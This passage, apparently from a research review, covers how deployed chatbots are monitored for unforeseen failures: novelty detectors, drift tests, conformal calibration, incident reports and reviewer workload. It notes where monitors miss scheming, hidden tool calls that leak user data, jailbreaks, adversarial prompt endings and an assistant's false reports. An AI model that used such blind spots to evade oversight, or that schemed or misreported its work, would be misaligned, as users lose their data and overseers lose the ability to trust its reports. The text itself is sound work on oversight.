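| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |

Detection improves with guard size, but slowly. The smallest Qwen guard with both novelty scores beat the largest Qwen guard without them, despite having about a twentieth of the parameters, though it needs a second model to compute perplexity. No guard of any size caught insecure code on its own. All these models are small compared with the leading chatbots, so we can only guess whether the trend continues at that scale.

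The largest Gemma model is an exception to the trend. Its guard was slightly better than the 9B one, but the novelty scores added only 0.4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suspect poor training settings, since they used the same ones for every size. The rule for λ may also have contributed. Recall on familiar unsafe conversations was 92.6% both before and after they added the two scores, as we would expect if the rule had allowed only a tiny weight.

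On all six models, more varied training data raised average recall by more than the novelty scores did (last column), which weakens the case for novelty detection. This is partly because the seven failures are novel relative to the training set but not to each other. For example, training the 9B guard on hidden tool calls raised its recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

Feng and colleagues tried to separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of training on one closely related failure. They trained six guards, each on the original data plus one other failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. If a single guard trained on all six failures does better than that, variety itself must help. On the 9B model, the single guard did much better on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%), did worse on jailbreaks (61.2% against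 68.6%), and was within about two points on the rest. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but can't be relied on.

That objection is fair, but the comparison favors the six guards over the single guard trained on varied failures. Each of the six has its own 1% false alarm rate, so together they may flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single guard flags 1%. Insecure code is a stronger reason for caution about broader training, because the single guard's recall there never exceeded 10.2% on any model. Developers can also only add failures that somebody has already thought of. Broader training still looks like the better first step, with novelty scores as a supplement for the failures it leaves out.

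### The cost in false alarms

Feng and colleagues also ran the Gemma 2 9B monitors, at the same thresholds, on their harmless Swahili conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

Suppose a service handles a million familiar safe conversations and 10,000 harmless ones in Swahili. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance would raise about 10,000 false alarms on the familiar conversations and 9,840 on the Swahili ones, so about 1% of the traffic would account for about half the false alarms.

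Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define "familiar" cut the rate to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. This repair takes few examples, but someone first has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the flagged conversations are harmless, and each new kind of unusual but harmless conversation needs its own examples. The Swahili set also contains no harmful conversations, so it can't show whether the guard's 0.0% means that it separates harmful from harmless Swahili or that it labels everything in Swahili safe. It also can't show whether the 20 examples made the detector more likely to miss harmful Swahili conversations.

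Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, found a similar problem with a different detector, which compares a chatbot's activations with the nearest of 50 to 200 clusters of safe examples. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe data, it flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless data from two unfamiliar collections, depending on the chatbot. The rate fell to at most 4.1% after they used labelled examples to adjust the scores within each cluster. They describe the labels as 1% of the unsafe and unfamiliar harmless data, but that comes to about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 harmless ones, so neither kind was still novel to the detector.

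### Other tests of unseen failures

Nobody appears to have replicated MOOD yet. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier version of it, and their tests of Mahalanobis distance on six chatbots come closest to an independent check. The AUROC was between 0.756 and 0.914, but at a 5% false positive rate the detector caught only 26% to 64% of unsafe cases. They used existing chatbots and standard collections of harmful text, so they didn't control what the models had already learned.

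In an earlier experiment, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did control the anomaly by using "quirky" language models, which researchers had trained to behave differently in certain contexts. They tried many kinds of internal features and scoring rules, but no detector worked across all the models and tasks. In MOOD, too, different novelty scores helped on different failures.

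Two results are more optimistic, but they depend on a milder kind of novelty. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a guard trained without any examples of certain risk topics did about as well on those topics, in three cases out of four, as a fully trained guard. However, a dangerous request on a new topic can share much of its wording with familiar dangerous requests, while a tool call that quietly emails out a user's data doesn't resemble them in this way.

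*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.935 on out-of-distribution benchmarks for probes that check a model's activations for 18 signs of misaligned thinking. The figures from Chen and colleagues show that AUROC can't be compared directly with recall at a 1% false positive rate. The probes' developers also listed the 18 signs beforehand and generated training conversations for them. Their test changes the setting in which misbehaviour appears, whereas MOOD keeps the misbehaviour itself out of the monitors' training.

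## Evidence from monitoring in use and what it asks of human oversight

MOOD includes labels showing which conversations contain failures, but a company running a chatbot has no such labels. The evidence from real use consists mainly of companies' own accounts of what went wrong, along with tests that imitate live traffic.

### The GPT-4o release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

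Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions and in a trial with a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the test and trial results and launched the update.

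By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a weaker check than it looked because it counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update also used as a new reward signal. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a trial that counts the same ratings shows an improvement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

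OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good.

This one case shows that favourable averages can hide a serious behaviour problem. It doesn't show how reliable testers' impressions are, because OpenAI doesn't say how many updates felt off but turned out fine. It also doesn't test novelty scores or model confidence, which neither account mentions. Sycophancy was a known risk that nobody had written a launch test for, so the case provides little evidence about failures that nobody has imagined.

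### Two later cases

A less serious case is better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to use goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to count those too. They found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit had not been revealed by a falling test score or a jump in a training metric.

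Months later, OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. Counting one word by personality was enough to find the pattern, but someone first had to think of counting it. By then the habit had spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 was already in training.

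Ordinary software changes can cause similar trouble. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming tools in March and April 2026. One was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it on every later turn as well, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Another change, an instruction to write less, passed several weeks of internal testing before one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

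Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. It says users made the repairs possible by sending specific, reproducible examples. It now plans broader tests and gradual rollouts for changes that could make the model less capable.

People noticed all these problems before any automated measure detected them. That is partly a selection effect, because a company can only write about a failure that someone has noticed. Users are also more likely to complain about flattery or forgetfulness than about a tool call they never see.

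### Monitoring a stream of traffic

An operator can watch for changes in the scores that a safety classifier gives to incoming prompts, rather than wait for complaints. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how much two sets of scores differ. Suppose 95% of the scores in a reference period were below 0.2, but only 70% of the latest 100 scores are. The difference at that point is 0.25, and the KS statistic is the largest such difference across the scale. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold set on unshifted traffic.

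Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from another source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. Four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 repeats made 800 runs. The monitor raised an alarm in all of them, but Leong counted only 86.8% as valid detections. In the others, it had gone off before the shift or on a matching stream with no shift. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift.

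Depending on the classifier, 2% to 9.5% of the unshifted 500-prompt streams caused a false alarm. At those rates, a service that handled a million prompts a day and checked them in batches of 500 would get 40 to 190 false alarms a day. For one classifier, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from several sources, including code and creative writing. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using a representative sample of those prompts.

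The main test is also easier than the problem overseers worry about. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so an alarm may only mean that the classifier recognised them as harmful. A smaller test used 22 harmful prompts with endings optimised to make one classifier rate them as safe. The monitor that read this classifier's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs, because the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. A monitor that read Llama Guard 3's scores detected it in 14 of 40 runs. The sample is small, and Leong's software accidentally cut off four of the endings. But any monitor that reads only a classifier's scores has the same limitation, because it can't detect inputs that the classifier is confidently wrong about.

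A single strange input is even harder to detect. One prompt in a window of 100 can move the KS statistic by at most 0.01, well below the alarm threshold of 0.187 in one of Leong's set-ups. In a simulation, about a fifth of the traffic had to change before the monitor detected it in at least 80% of runs. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of the traffic after about 930 prompts. However, its false alarm rates in two runs on varied harmless traffic were about 7% and nearly 100%, and Leong could not reconcile them.

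Pooling dilutes rare cases here, as it did in the typicality test on batches of images. If 100 conversations in a million contain a new kind of failure, they make up 0.01% of the traffic, which is 1/400 of the smallest share in Leong's simulation.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold on individual cases and comes with a mathematical guarantee. To block at least 90% of attacks, a developer would:

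1. Collect some attacks, say 99, that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Give each one a suspicion score.
3. Set the threshold so that it catches 90 of the 99.
4. Block every new conversation that reaches the threshold.

This works because a new attack from the same source as the 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 are ranked by score. The threshold catches it if it ranks in the top 90, which has a probability of 90%. This is true regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the classifier is.

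It depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. A new kind of attack may not be exchangeable with the old cases, because the classifier may give it an unusually low score and so place it in the bottom ten.

Conformal calibration therefore lets developers choose either the recall or the false positive rate, but not both, and only for attacks like those they have collected. Choosing a high recall leads to more false alarms, since a poor classifier can reach 90% recall only by blocking many harmless conversations.

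*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies the method to users who work towards a harmful request over several turns. It scores each turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses the calibrated threshold. One version adds a classifier's score to a novelty score, which is the average distance to the five nearest harmless examples. The guarantee held in the standard tests with as few as 15 calibration attacks.

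When Conf-Guard wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations, 47.2% of attacks written by people still succeeded against a chatbot that the researchers had made unusually compliant. The best existing classifier let through 56.2%. Blocking 90% of these attacks would therefore have meant stopping many more harmless conversations.

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by calibrating Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and testing it on three others. It usually still blocked the guaranteed share of attacks, but sometimes fell short, for instance when it used Llama Prompt Guard 2 as its classifier. The three test strategies were only mildly novel, because the same language model wrote the attacks for all 13 strategies, and an attack that a person invents later could differ much more.

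### Guarantees after a shift

Statisticians can sometimes repair a conformal guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new traffic. Leong tried this with sets of labels meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. When the traffic changed to paraphrased harmful requests, the sets based on Llama Guard 3 contained it only 17.5% of the time, and reweighting raised this to 19%. The drop is partly due to the study's design, since all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones were harmful.

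Reweighting failed because the model that estimated resemblance distinguished the old prompts from the new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every old prompt the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect. On a collection of real jailbreaks, Leong avoided this by compressing each prompt's representation to 32 numbers, and the share of correct sets rose from about 56% to 89%. But even with a perfect estimate of resemblance, reweighting needs some old cases that resemble the new ones, and a truly new failure may have none.

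Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, study language models that choose from a list of options and may decline to answer. They aim to keep errors below 10% of the answers given. They try a series of thresholds on labelled calibration data, from strict to permissive. For each one, they calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, and they stop when that figure exceeds 10%. On data like the calibration data, the chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of meeting the target.

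The researchers say plainly that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measured how often each method missed the target on shifted data:

| Basis for declining to answer | Tests over the 10% error target |
|---|---|
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 3 to 5 of 27 |
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 5 to 15 of 27 |
| Conformal sets, answering only if one option remains | 9 to 14 of 27 |

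The learned score did well, given that a 10% failure rate would mean about three misses in 27 tests even without a shift. It had an advantage because the data the researchers used to train it to predict errors included two other shifted datasets. The model's own confidence, used alone, was a much less reliable basis for declining to answer.

Saeed and colleagues also report that when only the frequencies of the correct answers in a stream changed, detectors based on confidence or on representations missed the shift. Counting the model's answers in windows of 50 and comparing the counts with their usual frequencies detected 95% to 99% of these shifts. An operator of a safety classifier could track the share of "unsafe" verdicts in the same way.

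### The workload for reviewers

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 contain a new kind of failure. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate raises about 10,000 false alarms. It catches about 45 of the failures if its recall is 44.8%, the MOOD average for a guard combined with Mahalanobis distance, or about 38 if we use only its recall on unseen kinds of failure.

Now suppose 2% of the conversations are harmless but in an unfamiliar language, and the monitor flags 98.4% of them, as it did with Swahili in MOOD. This adds about 19,700 false alarms. Adding 20 examples of the language to the familiar data would cut these to about 1,500. The table assumes that a reviewer spends three minutes on each flagged conversation.

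| Traffic | False alarms | Failures caught | Flags per failure caught | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in a familiar language | 10,000 | 45 | 220 | 500 |
| 2% in an unfamiliar language | 29,500 | 45 | 660 | 1,480 |
| The same, after adding 20 examples | 11,300 | 45 | 250 | 570 |

These figures depend heavily on how common the failure is. If 10,000 of the million conversations contained it, the same monitor would catch 4,480 of them and raise about 14,400 flags in total, so nearly one flag in three would be correct. Nobody knows how common unanticipated failures are, so an operator can't tell in advance which situation applies.

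A stronger model could check the flags before people do. If it dismissed 95% of the 10,000 false alarms and kept 36 of the 45 failures, reviewers would have about 540 conversations to read, and one in 15 would be a real failure. That would make the job manageable, provided the stronger model does not share the monitor's blind spots. It could not recover the 55 failures that the monitor never flagged.

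### Should a monitor look for novelty or for errors?

Guérin and colleagues would object to much of this work. They argue that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong outputs and that novelty is only a proxy for them. Networks get some familiar inputs wrong and many unfamiliar ones right, contrary to the proxy's assumption that they can be trusted on inputs like their training data and on no others.

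Guérin and colleagues would judge a monitor by how well it separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs make different mistakes, so each needs different alarms, but a novelty benchmark counts the same alarms as correct for both. The researchers compared six monitors on two networks and 27 collections of novel images, and found that novelty scores did not reliably identify the best monitor for catching errors. They also found that a monitor works better if developers first remove the training examples that the classifier gets wrong, because otherwise the monitor learns to accept those errors as normal.

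The Swahili result supports them, since a detector that flags nearly every harmless Swahili conversation would score very well on a novelty benchmark but make reviewers' work much harder. Saeed and colleagues reached a similar view from their own data. Predictions on inputs far from the training data were usually wrong in some of their shifted datasets and usually right in others. They therefore left distance out of the risk score and used it only to choose the threshold, which was stricter for inputs far from the training data.

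Counting errors requires knowing the right answers. Guérin and colleagues had labelled photographs, but an overseer who worries about unforeseen failures has no labelled examples and may not recognise an error on sight. For example, an assistant's false report about a to-do list looks fine to anyone who doesn't check the list.

Their argument concerns how to evaluate a monitor and leaves open which signals it should use. Feng and colleagues in effect follow it by counting the failures a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. By that measure, novelty scores still helped modestly. An operator can therefore use novelty as one signal among several and judge the whole system by how many failures reviewers find per hour.

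### Choosing what people review

Oversight systems commonly send reviewers the cases in which a model has low confidence. Reviewers then don't see the model's confident errors, which can be the worst ones. The prompt-injection detectors that Biswas tested were on average at least 99% confident that the attacks they missed were harmless, so a reviewer who saw only uncertain verdicts would have seen almost none of those attacks.

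According to Doku's *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), raising a confidence filter's threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining decisions if, and only if, the cases each increase removes are on average no more accurate than those it keeps. Doku checked this on film ratings, with confidence based on how many ratings the system already had. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training ratings, raising the threshold lowered accuracy at three points, as often as when cases were dropped at random. The rating counts did not reflect the change in viewers' tastes. Using disagreement between models or the age of the ratings reduced the number of drops in accuracy to one or two. Doku recommends testing the condition on held-out data before relying on a confidence filter. This is sensible, but the test can't cover a kind of failure missing from those data.

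Reviewers therefore need to read some randomly chosen conversations, including ones that no monitor flagged. The rarer the problem, the more they need to read. A problem that affects one conversation in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 300. If it affects only 100 in a million, the same chance requires a sample of about 30,000. Random audits suit widespread problems such as GPT-4o's flattery, but reviewers need a monitor to narrow the search for rare failures.

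Audits also put an upper limit on how often the monitors miss failures. If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 random unflagged conversations, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate in such conversations is below 0.1%. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million unflagged conversations, so a clean audit shouldn't reassure anyone about rare but catastrophic behaviour.

A purely random sample includes few responses from small groups. Of 1,000 random ChatGPT responses, only about 25 would have used the Nerdy personality, which produced most of the mentions of goblins. Reviewers would see more of such groups if they sampled a minimum number of responses from each language, feature and model version. They also need the record of the assistant's actions, because the visible reply may not show that the assistant made a hidden tool call.

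Some signals should trigger more than routine sampling. In Saeed and colleagues' system, after an alarm about the stream, the model applies a stricter standard for which questions it answers. An operator could also draw an extra random sample from the traffic that set off the alarm, since the alarm doesn't show whether anything harmful has happened. The GPT-4o case supports delaying a release until someone has investigated testers' doubts, even if every measured average has improved.

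### When harmless novelty becomes familiar

Reviewers can't read all 19,700 flagged Swahili conversations, so they would probably read a sample and, if it looked harmless, tell the monitor to accept the rest. Feng and colleagues recommend this kind of repair. But suppose one in 200 of the flagged conversations is harmful. A sample of 50 has a 78% chance of containing no harmful ones. Once the monitor treats Swahili as familiar, it may accept the harmful conversations along with the harmless ones.

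Developers can test for this before they deploy the updated monitor. They can translate the unsafe English conversations they already have into Swahili and compare how many the monitor catches with and without the update. If recall drops sharply, the update has made the monitor miss unsafe content in Swahili as well as stopping it from flagging the language itself. The test only covers kinds of harm the developers already know about, so the random sample should still include Swahili after the update.

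For services that run for a long time, Leong recommends updating the reference period continually, so that slow, harmless changes in traffic don't cause alarms. But slow, harmful changes would also go undetected. Suppose the share of sycophantic replies grows by one percentage point a month, and the monitor raises an alarm at a difference of ten points. If the monitor compares each month with the previous one, it never raises an alarm because the difference is always one point, whereas a comparison with the month of launch would trigger an alarm after ten months.

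An operator can keep both references, using the recent one to catch sudden changes and the original to catch slow ones. The original will also produce more false alarms as ordinary use changes, so people will have to read some of the conversations to find out which alarms are false.
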